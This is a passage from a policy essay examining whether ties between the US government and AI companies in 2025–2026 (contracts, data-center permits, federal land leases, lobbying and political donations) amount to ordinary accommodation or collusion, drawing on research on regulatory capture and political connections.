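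Congress controls federal money and can summon witnesses, and its members answer to different voters than the president does. A president and a lab that needed money or new legal powers for a scheme would have to get them past hundreds of legislators with reasons to ask questions. Congress also decides whether favors outlast an administration. Bloomberg Government points out that Trump's order against state AI laws would need a statute to do so, and objections from Senate Republicans had already defeated a proposed ten-year moratorium on those laws.

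Congress can also divide oversight among several agencies, so that a company would have to win over all of them. Moss and Carpenter report this as a prominent idea in the study of capture, but they also cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty's point that in a very technical field, each small agency may know so little that it relies on the industry even more. This problem seems likely to arise with AI.

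Stigler thought that competition between parties limits what politicians can charge for favors, because voters can replace a party that charges too much. He expected a dominant party to invite more requests for protection and charge more for each. An executive who helps a president break the law also risks prosecution under the next one. Coalitions against an industry can form quickly when the public learns of a problem. Moss and Carpenter note that Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, against fierce opposition from the chemical industry, after the press revealed the contamination at Love Canal in New York.

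Most of the research Moss and Carpenter draw on concerns agencies that publish proposed rules and invite comments. A president can telephone a chief executive, or an agency can negotiate a contract, without publishing a proposal or inviting comments.

### The dangers of a powerful regulator

People who fear the labs often want a strong federal regulator. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that such a body would create its own problems. He wrote that regulatory capture "need not be a corrupt" process, because officials who deal constantly with a lab's experts, and know less than they do, find it hard not to defer to them.

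Ball worried at least as much about industries that AI threatens. A central regulator would be a "legal chokepoint" where doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies could lobby for rules that slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review its work. He thought elected politicians should settle such conflicts openly.

He said less about political abuse, noting that labs would have to trust an aggressive regulator not to use their confidential information against them. But the larger danger follows from his reasoning. A president who controlled the chokepoint could threaten to close it, as McChesney's legislators threaten the brewers, and might ask for changes in how a model answers political questions.

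As an alternative, Ball proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by government, certify labs that volunteer. Certified labs would be protected from some lawsuits when customers misuse their models. Several bodies would compete, so none would control the whole industry, although a president could still pressure the officials who authorize them. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would instead have courts apply the general law of fraud, contract and injury, because he expects AI-specific rules to invite capture and biased enforcement.

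Anthropic has proposed giving the government authority to block frontier models that fail independent safety checks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) that whether regulation restrains companies or serves them "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." That is also a fair answer to Ball, because a president would find it harder to abuse a power to block only models that fail an independent test than a general power to approve or refuse them.

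### Dependence without a plot

The main reply is that mutual dependence can grow out of ordinary motives, as when a lab offers a discount to win business and an agency accepts it to save money. Research on capture gives this some support. Moss and Carpenter think that unspoken exchanges are far more common than illegal purchases of influence, and that industry may need neither if officials have absorbed its view of the world. An official who sincerely believes that America must beat China, and that one lab is essential to doing so, will protect that lab without getting anything in return. None of this research shows that such officials go on to help anyone keep power illegally.

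The four checks also depend partly on people expecting them to last. Executives hedge because they expect another party to win eventually. If they doubted that, they would have less reason to hedge and more reason to commit to whoever was in power. People who see the ties as ordinary lobbying can reply that plotters would first have to get past rivals, judges and an opposition that still function. This is a good answer as long as the government can still replace its suppliers and outsiders can find out what the models were built to do.

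Gifts, praise and White House dinners fit both ordinary lobbying and collusion, so the differences should appear when the relationship comes under strain. No single row in the table would prove collusion, because governments keep some contracts secret for lawful reasons and sometimes punish suppliers out of spite.

| Question | If companies are accommodating whoever governs | If dependence is turning into collusion |
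|---|---|---|
| What follows a refusal? | The company loses some business or favor, a rival steps in, and both sides carry on | Refusals become rare, or each side gives way because it cannot afford a break |
| Do the ties survive a change of power? | The company courts the winners, who renegotiate or drop the old deals | The same arrangements continue whoever wins, or the partners try to prevent the change |
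| Are the terms public? | Mostly, and Congress and the courts can examine the rest | The partners hide the important terms from Congress, courts and rivals |
| Can the government replace the supplier? | Yes, at a tolerable cost | Only by halting work it considers essential |
| Who decides how the models behave? | The company, within the law and a contract that others can inspect | A few officials and executives, in private |

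## What the contracts, permits and policy documents of 2025 show

In 2025 the government dealt with AI companies mainly through contracts, permits and rules. How hard it would be for a lab or an agency to end the relationship depends on what they signed. The documents show fairly well who gained, how freely officials could choose the winners, and what each side would lose by leaving.

### The Pentagon awards

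The $200 million that CDAO announced for each of the four labs in July 2025 was a ceiling, the most it could pay under each agreement unless the terms changed. The agency pays as it orders work, and it may order very little. The Defense Department had published a separate notice of OpenAI's agreement a month earlier. The department committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the ceiling.

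Even the full $200 million would have made little difference to most of these companies. Alphabet, Google's parent, publishes its revenue, but the other revenue figures below are rounded press estimates, and xAI's excludes the social network X, which xAI had bought that March. The comparison overstates the awards' relative size because it assumes that the Pentagon spends everything in a single year, whereas *Pentagon Awards Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI Contracts* (Bowden, 2025) describes two-year contracts.

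| Company | Revenue in 2025 | $200 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $403 billion | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | about $13 billion | 1.5% |
| Anthropic | about $4.5 billion | 4% |
| xAI | under $500 million | more than 40% |

xAI was the only company that could have come to rely on the Pentagon's money, but it was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month. The whole award would have covered about six days of that spending, so xAI depended far more on its investors than on the Pentagon.

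The awards were worth more for the larger contracts they could lead to than for the money they provided. They paid for prototypes, and OpenAI's was an other transaction agreement, which frees officials from many of the usual purchasing rules. If a prototype succeeds, the law often lets the Pentagon give its maker a much larger production contract without a new competition. Officials therefore had wide discretion in choosing the labs and later in deciding which to keep. They used some of it to avoid relying on one supplier, since four competitors got the same ceiling. xAI's inclusion is harder to interpret. Its chatbot, Grok, had posted praise of Hitler less than a week before the announcement, but the Pentagon went ahead. Perhaps officials did not much care, or perhaps they wanted as many suppliers as possible.

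A model becomes hard to replace once it works inside classified systems. Anthropic had a head start there, because it had offered its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies since 2024 through Amazon's secure cloud and Palantir, a data-analysis company. To switch, an agency would need another lab with cleared staff and an approved system, and Lehane had complained that clearance for classified work could take a year or longer. It would also have to test the new model on its own tasks and rework the software around it. A contract's ceiling doesn't measure this difficulty, since an agency could pay a lab $2 million and still need a year to replace it.

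### Forty-two cents an agency

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for AI models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, negotiated the prices in a series of agreements under a program called OneGov. In September GSA (2025) announced that xAI would provide its models for 42 cents per agency for 18 months, which would come to $168 if 400 agencies signed up. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025) pointed out that this undercut the $1 a year that OpenAI was charging.

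xAI obviously did not do this for the $168. It promised engineers to help agencies fit Grok into their daily work, and training for their staff. It also offered an "upgrade path" to paid subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and security suited to government work. Software companies often sell this way to any large customer, and they accept a loss at the start because people dislike changing tools they know.

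The politics of the deal were less ordinary. Musk thanked Trump and his administration in the announcement. Fortune (2025) suggested that the deal might reset a relationship that had broken down in a public feud, and FedScoop reported that it had been delayed after controversies at xAI. Officials evidently had the discretion to delay xAI and then approve it. The agreement does not show whether they waited because of Grok's behavior, the feud or paperwork.

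According to Fortune, GSA kept the OneGov agreements short so that no single model would dominate, although xAI's was the longest. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list that uses the administration's newer name for AI, "super intelligence," now lists OpenAI's product at a 50% discount on tokens until December 2028 and Anthropic's at 40% off until January 2029. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI companies use to measure and bill usage. An agency whose use would cost $1 million a year at full price would once have paid OpenAI $1. It would now pay OpenAI $500,000, or Anthropic $600,000. Google and xAI still charge less than 50 cents an agency, but their offers expire in early 2027.

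For two of the labs, the nearly free trial became a normal sale within about a year, probably in part because employees had got used to the tools. Many more could do so now that the Pentagon has opened a chatbot service to about three million military and civilian staff, starting with Google's Gemini in December 2025. But GSA still lists five competing AI developers and a platform where agencies can evaluate different models. An employee who drafts memos with ChatGPT could learn to use Gemini in an afternoon, though an agency that had built its system for processing benefit claims around one model might need many months to switch.

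The 2025 contracts therefore created some dependence, mostly through classified work and to a lesser extent through habit. The labs hardly needed the money. Canceling all of these agreements at the end of the year would probably have inconvenienced the government more than it would have hurt the labs financially.

### Executive Order 14318, step by step

Trump's July order on data-center permits could matter more to the labs, because they can't train or run models without electricity and buildings. The text in the Federal Register names no company. It sets out which projects qualify for help and what help they can get.

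A data center or a related project, such as a power plant, a transmission line or a chip factory, can qualify by meeting any one of four conditions: its sponsor commits at least $500 million, as determined by the commerce secretary; it adds more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand; it protects national security; or the secretary of defense, the interior, commerce or energy designates it.

That last route matters less for data centers than for related projects. The order covers only AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, and any project that adds that much demand qualifies automatically. The risk of favoritism therefore seems to lie mainly in the related projects, where the secretaries' discretion matters. The order itself favors some of these, since its list of energy equipment names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal power but not wind or solar.

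Trump ordered the Commerce Department to start a financial support initiative, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Lehane had asked for several of these in March. The order doesn't specify an amount, and officials can spend only what Congress provides, but it lets them decide who gets the support.

**Environmental review.** The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. Categorical exclusions exempt some routine kinds of action from detailed study. Trump gave agencies ten days to find existing exclusions that might speed up these projects, and told a White House council to work with them on new ones.

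The order also presumes that federal aid worth less than half of a project's cost does not give the government substantial control over the project, so the aid alone does not trigger a review. For example, a $4.9 billion federal loan for a $10 billion data center would not trigger one, though the project might still need a review for another reason, such as a lease of federal land.

**Other permits.** The Environmental Protection Agency was to change its rules on air, water and toxic waste to speed up approvals on both private and federal land, and to look for contaminated sites that developers could reuse. The Army was to consider a single nationwide permit for the work that data centers require in streams and wetlands. Wildlife officials would assess ten years of typical construction together instead of project by project. A federal permitting council could list projects and their review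 schedules on a public website, which would help outsiders see who was getting faster treatment.

Officials have much more freedom in allocating federal land. The order requires the Defense Department to lease land competitively, but it puts no such condition on the Interior and Energy Departments. They consult the industry and then ask the Commerce Department which sponsors should receive sites. Other laws still apply, but the order itself creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer that lost a site to a friend of the president would need grounds to sue under another law.

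A later president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump revoked Biden's order on the same subject. Revoking it would not undo the data centers already built, and a company that has spent billions building on federal land would have reason to stay on good terms with the government, its landlord.

### Where the federal land went

The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites in April 2025. In July it selected four of them, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. Its *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* suggested that it might choose developers by the end of the year. In three of those states the decisions took until the summer of 2026.

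The Department of Energy offered long leases on land at Idaho National Laboratory for AI data centers and expected projects to be viable without direct government funding, according to *DOE Opportunity to Lease INL Land for AI Data Centers* (McDonald, Greenberg and colleagues, 2025). Applicants could also discuss providing computing to the department. A developer that agreed to do so would have the department as both landlord and customer, and the two could start to depend on each other.

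In Kentucky, the Department of Energy chose Brookfield, an investment company, to build and run a data center at Paducah, where the government once enriched uranium. NextEra, an energy company, will supply the power. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion. It also quotes Andy Barr, a Republican congressman from the state, who said he "personally advocated with the Secretary" for the project. Members of Congress often do this for factories and bridges, but it shows that a formal request for offers does not keep politics out.

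Amentum, an engineering contractor, won the right to negotiate for a site in South Carolina after a competition. NNSA (2026), the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons, cautioned that this was not a final lease.

In Tennessee the department asked for proposals, received some and turned them all down for the time being. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that a spokesman's only explanation was that the department was concentrating on other sites. In August 2026, more than a year after Trump's order, the same spokesman said the department was focusing on completing and signing leases in Kentucky and Ohio. The companies that had prepared bids in Tennessee could do little about the rejection. Officials clearly had a lot of discretion, though they need not have had a bad motive.

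The department announced its largest project in March 2026, at another former uranium plant near Piketon, Ohio, which was not among the four states. SB Energy, which belongs to SoftBank, plans a 10-gigawatt data center there, more than five times the size of the one in Kentucky. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) says that $33.3 billion for gas power plants comes from Japan under a trade agreement with Trump. It mentions no competition for the site.

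Of everything in the permit record, SoftBank's deal for federal land, which the Commerce Department helped arrange, looks most like a favor to an ally. SoftBank's chief executive had stood beside Trump at the Stargate announcement. A more ordinary explanation is that Trump wanted Japanese investment, and SoftBank was a Japanese company already spending heavily on American data centers.

Five months later, OpenAI agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts for 20 years, according to *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026). SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus. Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and support its credit. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028.

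It is not clear how much of the Pike County data center complex will be on federal land. Forster (2026), in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*, reported that SB Energy had asked Ohio's environmental agency for permission to build on about 1,016 acres of private land, most of it farmland around the old plant. The company said it would use both private and federal land but had not settled the layout. SB Energy would pay no property tax on the federal site, but workers are still cleaning up radioactive contamination there, and the cleanup will probably continue into the 2030s. In August, Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026) still described a mix of private and federal land.

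The private land matters to the argument about dependence because, if a president threatened to withhold the federal site, SB Energy could try to build more on the farmland and OpenAI would still have its data center. The threat would be stronger once expensive buildings stood on government property.

By late 2026, the developers the department had announced in Ohio, Kentucky and South Carolina were SB Energy, Brookfield, NextEra and Amentum. None is a frontier lab. OpenAI was the closest to benefiting, as the tenant of a company that might build partly on federal land.

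### What states, counties and utilities still controlled

Federal officials could offer land and speed up their own permits, but they could not complete these projects alone. SB Energy needs Ohio's permission because its construction would affect streams and wetlands. Kentucky's Public Service Commission has to approve the agreement to supply electricity. The two counties around the Tennessee sites adopted two-year bans on data centers, though Pounds notes that the bans do not apply inside the city of Oak Ridge.

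Local governments also bargain over tax. Pike County (2026) published the terms it was proposing to SB Energy and asked residents for comments before signing. Each data-center building would be free of property tax for 15 years. In return the company would pay the county, schools and other local bodies $1.5 billion if it put up all 17 planned buildings. The payments would work like this:

- SB Energy would pay $120 million between signing and September 2029, whether or not any building was operating.
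- It would then pay about $5.4 million a year for each operating building for 15 years. For 17 buildings, that makes $1.38 billion.

If SB Energy built only five, the total would fall to about $526 million. These terms are easier to inspect than most of what the companies negotiated in Washington, and residents can see what they would lose if the company withdrew.

OpenAI courts local people who can obstruct its plans much as it courts the president, and it evidently thinks their goodwill is worth paying for. It has promised a $40 million community fund in Pike County and offered each of about 844,000 Ohio students $100 in credits for its coding tool.

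Utilities have a more practical kind of power, because most of the campus can't operate until its transmission lines are built, and a presidential order can't speed up the delivery of transformers. SB Energy has agreed to invest $4.2 billion in the lines with the utility AEP Ohio.

### How much Stargate needed Washington

OpenAI's main building program has made little use of federal land. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank added five Stargate sites, in Texas, New Mexico, Ohio and an undisclosed place in the Midwest. Fortune (2025) reported that this brought the plans to nearly 7 gigawatts and more than $400 billion over three years. By April 2026 Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted seven American locations and projected more than 9 gigawatts by 2029. Only 0.3 gigawatts was running, all in Abilene, Texas. None of the seven locations is an Energy Department site.

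Stargate predated Trump's return to office and ran on private money, so his main contribution in January 2025 was publicity. Faster federal permits might help the project later, but most approvals for a building on private land come from states, counties and utilities. If Trump had turned against Stargate at the end of 2025, he could have delayed it and perhaps scared some investors, but he could not easily have stopped it. He would also have been attacking a project he had presented as one of his early successes. Each side therefore had something to lose, but not enough to fit the definition of mutual dependence.

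### What the labs asked for and what they got

Rule changes usually apply to everyone, unlike contracts and land. On his first day in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order, which had required labs to tell the government about their largest training runs and share safety test results. This freed every lab from the requirement, including those that had given him nothing. No official chose which labs would benefit, and another president could bring the requirement back.

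The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan before publishing it in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all sent detailed proposals in March. The three companies agreed much more on electricity and government purchasing than on export controls or state laws.

| Request in March 2025 | Who asked | Did they get it in 2025? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster permits and more power for data centers | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes, as far as federal agencies could provide it |
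| More government use of AI | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes |
| Looser limits on chip exports to friendly countries | OpenAI, Microsoft, Google | Mostly. The Commerce Department dropped Biden's rule in May |
| Federal testing of models for security risks | OpenAI, Anthropic | Partly. The plan gave a federal center the job, but labs could decline |
| Loans, tax credits and purchase commitments for computing | OpenAI | Partly. Trump's July order allowed for support but provided no money |
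| Protection from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Not in the plan, which proposed steering some federal money away from states with burdensome rules |
| A secure right to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | No. The plan did not mention it, and the courts kept the question |
| A ban on selling China Nvidia's H20 chip | Anthropic | Briefly. The government blocked sales in April and gave way in July |

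The labs did best when their requests suited an administration that already wanted to build quickly and beat China, and worse when they needed Congress or the courts. Trump said in a speech that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they used, but his opinion did not settle any copyright lawsuits. Anthropic lost on the H20 chip to Nvidia, which had more money at stake and better access to the president. Two of OpenAI's most valuable requests are missing from the plan, which is odd if the plan came from a settled alliance between the White House and the labs.

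The plan also included things the labs had not asked for. One was a recommendation that the government buy only from developers whose models are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias." Trump turned this into a separate executive order the same day. Under the order, if an agency ends a contract because a model breaks the rules on bias, the company must pay to remove the model. Officials decide what counts as bias, subject to the contract and the courts.

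This order matters more to the question of collusion than the size of the Pentagon awards, because it lets officials use purchasing to influence how models answer political questions. The text allows them to stop a lab from slipping its own politics into software that civil servants use, which seems reasonable. But it does little to prevent them from rewarding whichever lab flatters the president.

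The plan also directed officials to review Biden-era investigations by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI. This is an example of the weakening oversight in the five-step argument, although reviewing a case is different from dropping it, and any lab or software company might benefit. The plan supported research into how models work and how to control them as well, which safety researchers had wanted for years.

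### When the government took a share

Two deals in August 2025 went well beyond lobbying, and neither involved a frontier lab.

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to be weak enough for sale to China under Biden's export rules. When the Trump administration blocked those sales in April, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion loss on chips it could no longer sell. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days the company announced that the government would allow sales again. In August Trump revealed that the government would get 15% of the revenue from those sales in return. AMD, a rival chipmaker, accepted the same terms.

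The government would receive $150 million on $1 billion of sales. It could therefore make money by allowing exports that it had restricted for national security. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a 2018 law forbids fees for considering an export license. Nvidia told investors later that month that officials expected the money but had not published a rule requiring it. China discouraged its companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter that ended in October, which would have yielded $7.5 million. In December Trump offered Nvidia a similar deal on a more powerful chip, with the government receiving 25%.

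This was much closer to coercion than to ordinary accommodation. The government blocked Nvidia's product and then let the company pay to have the block removed, as in McChesney's example of legislators and the beer tax. Nvidia had little reason to fight, because keeping 85% of the revenue was better than getting none. It could have survived without the deal, since it was still selling to the rest of the world.

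Intel was in a weaker position because it was losing money and waiting for billions of dollars in grants that the Biden administration had awarded under a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. In early August Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. Tan went to the White House. Less than two weeks later Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion, and Trump dropped his demand. Intel had already expected to receive nearly all of the $8.9 billion as grants or under an existing defense program.

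The government paid $20.47 a share for its stake in Intel, when the market price was $24.80. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most questions. That limits how much an administration can interfere in the company, but it also gives Intel's managers a very large shareholder that has promised to support them.

Of the exchanges in 2025, the government's stake in Intel comes closest to mutual dependence. The government now loses money when Intel does badly, and it also writes the trade rules, awards the defense contracts and enforces the competition laws that affect Intel and its rivals. Intel would find it hard to refuse a request from the government, its largest shareholder. But both sides published the main terms, and the government can sell its shares. For AI labs, the deal matters mostly as a precedent, and people later proposed public stakes in AI companies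 too.

### What the documents cannot settle

None of these documents records a promise to help anyone keep power illegally. People who made such a promise would not write it in documents like these, and under the definition of collusion used here they would not need to say it aloud. The documents can show that officials had the freedom to do favors, as with the land in Ohio, but not what anyone said to SoftBank's chief executive in private or what he thought he was getting.

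Motives are just as hard to establish, because a signed agreement would look the same whatever the reasons behind it. Officials defended the H20 sales by arguing that China would be worse off relying on American chips than building its own. That may have been their real reason, but they may also have wanted the money or liked Huang.

Earlier commitments sometimes show what would have happened anyway. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's AI order, months before the technology companies donated to the inauguration, so the donations did not buy the repeal. Biden had also already offered federal land for data centers. The H20 reversal is more likely to have resulted from a company's access to the president, because it came so soon after Huang's visit.

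## What lobbying figures and studies of political connections show

The documents from 2025 don't establish motives, but spending is also recorded, and economists have ways to test what companies get for it. Any company that lobbies the federal government must report each quarter roughly what it spent, which issues it raised and which offices it contacted, but not what anyone said.

### How much the companies spent

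| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19M | $24M | $26M | $6.0M |
| Alphabet (Google) | $14M | $15M | $17M | $5.3M |
| Microsoft | $10M | $10M | $10M | $3.0M |
| Nvidia | $0.6M | $0.6M | $5.0M | $1.3M |
| Anthropic | $0.3M | $0.7M | $3.1M | $2.0M |
| OpenAI | $0.3M | $1.8M | $3.0M | $1.2M |

Most of the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns for tighter rules on money in politics. The 2026 figures are from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and Anthropic's 2025 total is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The remaining older figures are rounded from OpenSecrets, which compiles lobbying disclosures.

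The companies' filings mostly match these numbers. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists $890,000 for the last quarter of 2025, the same figure as in Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). Anthropic (2026) reported $1,560,000 for the first quarter of 2026, which newspapers rounded to $1.6 million.

Estimates of Google's spending differ. For the spring of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google and Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet, probably because Issue One adds filings from subsidiaries. The newest totals are also inconsistent. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, puts the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, up 23% from the previous quarter. That implies $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the table shows only $4.4 million. POGO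 may be adding fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own figure should already include those fees, so adding them counts some money twice. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September.

Federal lobbying spending rose 16% in 2025, Trump's first year back in office, to $5.33 billion, according to LegiList. Meta's spending rose 8% and Alphabet's about 12%, both less than the overall increase, while Microsoft's fell slightly. Spending rose sharply at Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had barely lobbied before. The six companies together accounted for about 1.2% of federal lobbying spending, and OpenAI and Anthropic together for about 0.1%.

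These sums are tiny relative to the companies' revenue. For every $1 million of revenue in 2025, Alphabet spent about $41 on lobbying, OpenAI $230 and Anthropic $690. Anthropic has since grown fast, taking in $16.96 billion between July and September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). At that rate, it takes about 15 minutes to earn the record $2 million it spent on lobbying in the spring quarter.

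Drug companies have long lobbied heavily, since the federal government decides what they may sell and much of what they are paid. According to *Robo-Trump*, a Public Citizen report (Claypool, 2025), they spent $341 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, and technology companies spent $314 million. But the technology total includes companies such as Samsung, Tencent and eBay, and Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia together spent only about $41 million, about an eighth of the drug industry's total. People don't generally take the drug industry's lobbying as a sign that it is helping a president escape the law, and the AI companies' smaller spending is no better evidence of that.

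### Who counts as an AI lobbyist

The most widely quoted figure on AI lobbying also comes from Public Citizen. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) found that 3,570 people lobbied on AI in 2025, or 26% of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, up from 11% in 2022.

Tanglis and O'Grady searched filings to the House of Representatives for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centers and some related terms. They counted every lobbyist whose filings mentioned one of these terms at least once in the year. Someone who spent the year on hospital payments and raised AI diagnosis at one meeting therefore counts the same as a lobbyist who works full time for OpenAI. Tanglis and O'Grady say that the lobbyists they counted work on many issues, and that a keyword search misses some lobbying, for example when a company writes "energy infrastructure" and means data centers.

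The list of the biggest clients shows how wide the category is. The US Chamber of Commerce has 91 lobbyists, Microsoft has 63, and Walmart and the American Hospital Association have 28 each. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hiring, which supports the complaint that Congress hears mostly from business.

Businesses disagree about AI policy, however. Outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*, and some of it came from the labs' opponents. The record industry's trade group, which wants AI companies to respect copyright, paid more than $1 million. A songwriters' society paid outside lobbyists more than Anthropic did. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "effectively throttled"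 federal regulation, but a count of lobbyists on several sides can't establish which side won or why.

The count does show that companies in almost every industry felt they had to follow AI. Even a critic can describe this as normal. Michael Beckel of Issue One told Fortune (2026) that companies in all sectors "want to have friends in Washington who will listen to their perspectives."

### Inaugurations, elections and a ballroom

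Critics often add lobbying to other kinds of political spending, although the law treats them very differently.

| Kind of spending | Legal limit | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | None | Quarterly totals, issues and offices contacted |
| Gifts to an inauguration | None for American donors | Names and amounts, for gifts of $200 or more |
| Super PACs | None, but federal contractors may not give | Donors and amounts, though a donor can be a nonprofit that hides its own |
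| Company PACs | $5,000 per employee each year | Larger donors, and the candidates who receive the money |
| Gifts to White House building projects | No fixed limit | Whatever the donor or the White House releases |

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise unlimited sums as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A company with federal contracts may not contribute to one, but its executives can give their own money, as Brockman and his wife did when they gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. The ban therefore does little to stop a contractor's owners from becoming major financial backers of the president.

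Claypool counted $21.6 million in donations from the technology sector to Trump's 2025 inauguration, roughly 9% of the $239 million the inaugural committee raised. Most large donors gave $1 million. Anthropic gave $50,000. An inauguration gift comes after the election and cannot help anyone win it, so its obvious purpose is to gain goodwill.

Money for Trump's new White House ballroom is more troubling, because it pays for something the president personally wants and the disclosure rules are weakest. The White House released a list of donors in October 2025 without saying how much each had given. The largest sum Claypool reports is $22 million from Google, which paid it to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over his suspension from YouTube. A settlement can still be a favor if the lawsuit was weak, or a payment made under pressure, so calling it a gift doesn't explain why Google paid.

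Claypool adds up these categories and gets more than $1.1 billion in "influence spending" by the technology industry during the 2024 election campaign and most of 2025. The largest part is $764.5 million in political money from 13 donors, of which Elon Musk gave $351 million, or 46%. Without Musk, political spending falls to $413.5 million and the share from Republican-leaning donors falls from 74% to 52%. About $103 million of the total came from people who mainly support Democrats, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so it makes little sense to treat that money as part of the industry's ties to Trump.

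Musk is also a special case for the argument about collusion. He owned a frontier lab, spent more on the election than anyone else in the industry and then worked inside the government. If one person's money and office could keep a lab and a president allied, his should have, but he and Trump were feuding in public by June 2025.

Election spending has grown since. The AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs by July 2026, according to Quartz (2026), but not all of the industry's money supports the same policies. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to a group that wants more regulation.

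### How economists measure a connection

A company's political spending is easier to find out than the return on it. Economists have mainly used two methods to estimate that return.

An *event study* measures how a company's share price moves on the day its political connections change. Suppose a company's shares usually move 1.5% when the market moves 1%. On the day a former director of the company joins the cabinet, the market rises 2%, so the shares should rise about 3%. If they rise 5%, the extra 2% is the *abnormal return*. If the company was worth $50 billion, investors valued the appointment at $1 billion. The researcher then checks whether shares in similar companies without the connection rose as much, in case other news about the industry explains the rise.

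This method measures what investors expect, and they may be wrong. It also can't show whether they expect better information, an unfair contract or a crime.

The other method compares connected and unconnected companies directly, by checking which ones won contracts, escaped penalties or received exemptions. Connected companies tend to be larger and better at dealing with government anyway, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of their connections. The better studies therefore look for a sudden change, such as an election, that alters a company's connections without otherwise changing the company.

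### What the studies found

Raymond Fisman's *Estimating the Value of Political Connections* (2001), the classic event study on the subject, examined how Indonesian share prices responded to rumors about President Suharto's health. Suharto had ruled for about three decades, and such rumors shook the stock market six times between 1995 and 1997. Among 79 companies that a consulting firm had rated from 1 to 5 for their dependence on Suharto, the most dependent lost the most each time. Rumors only raised the chance of his death, so Fisman scaled the losses up, using investors' guess that the whole market would fall 20% if he died suddenly. By this estimate, roughly a quarter of the best-connected companies' value came from their ties to him.

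Fisman and several co-authors later applied the same approach to Vice President Dick Cheney, who had run the oil-services company Halliburton. They looked at companies with personal ties to Cheney when he had heart trouble, when he joined the Republican ticket in 2000 and when the odds of a Republican victory changed. They estimated the value of the ties at zero, with little uncertainty. The researchers credited American institutions with limiting favors to connected companies.

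Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found a large effect in the same country a few years later. In November 2008, during the financial crisis, news broke that Timothy Geithner would be treasury secretary. Among several hundred listed financial companies, those with earlier ties to Geithner gained about 6% more than expected after one full day of trading and about 12% more after ten. They lost ground in January when a tax problem threatened his confirmation. The researchers thought investors expected an official in a hurry to rely on people he already knew. This explanation doesn't require corruption, but it gives some reason to doubt that officials would keep their distance from companies they know in a future AI emergency.

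Studies of contracts and tariffs also find favoritism. Eitan Goldman and colleagues found that after Republicans won Congress in 1994, large American companies with former Republican officials on their boards gained federal contracts, while those with former Democratic officials lost them.

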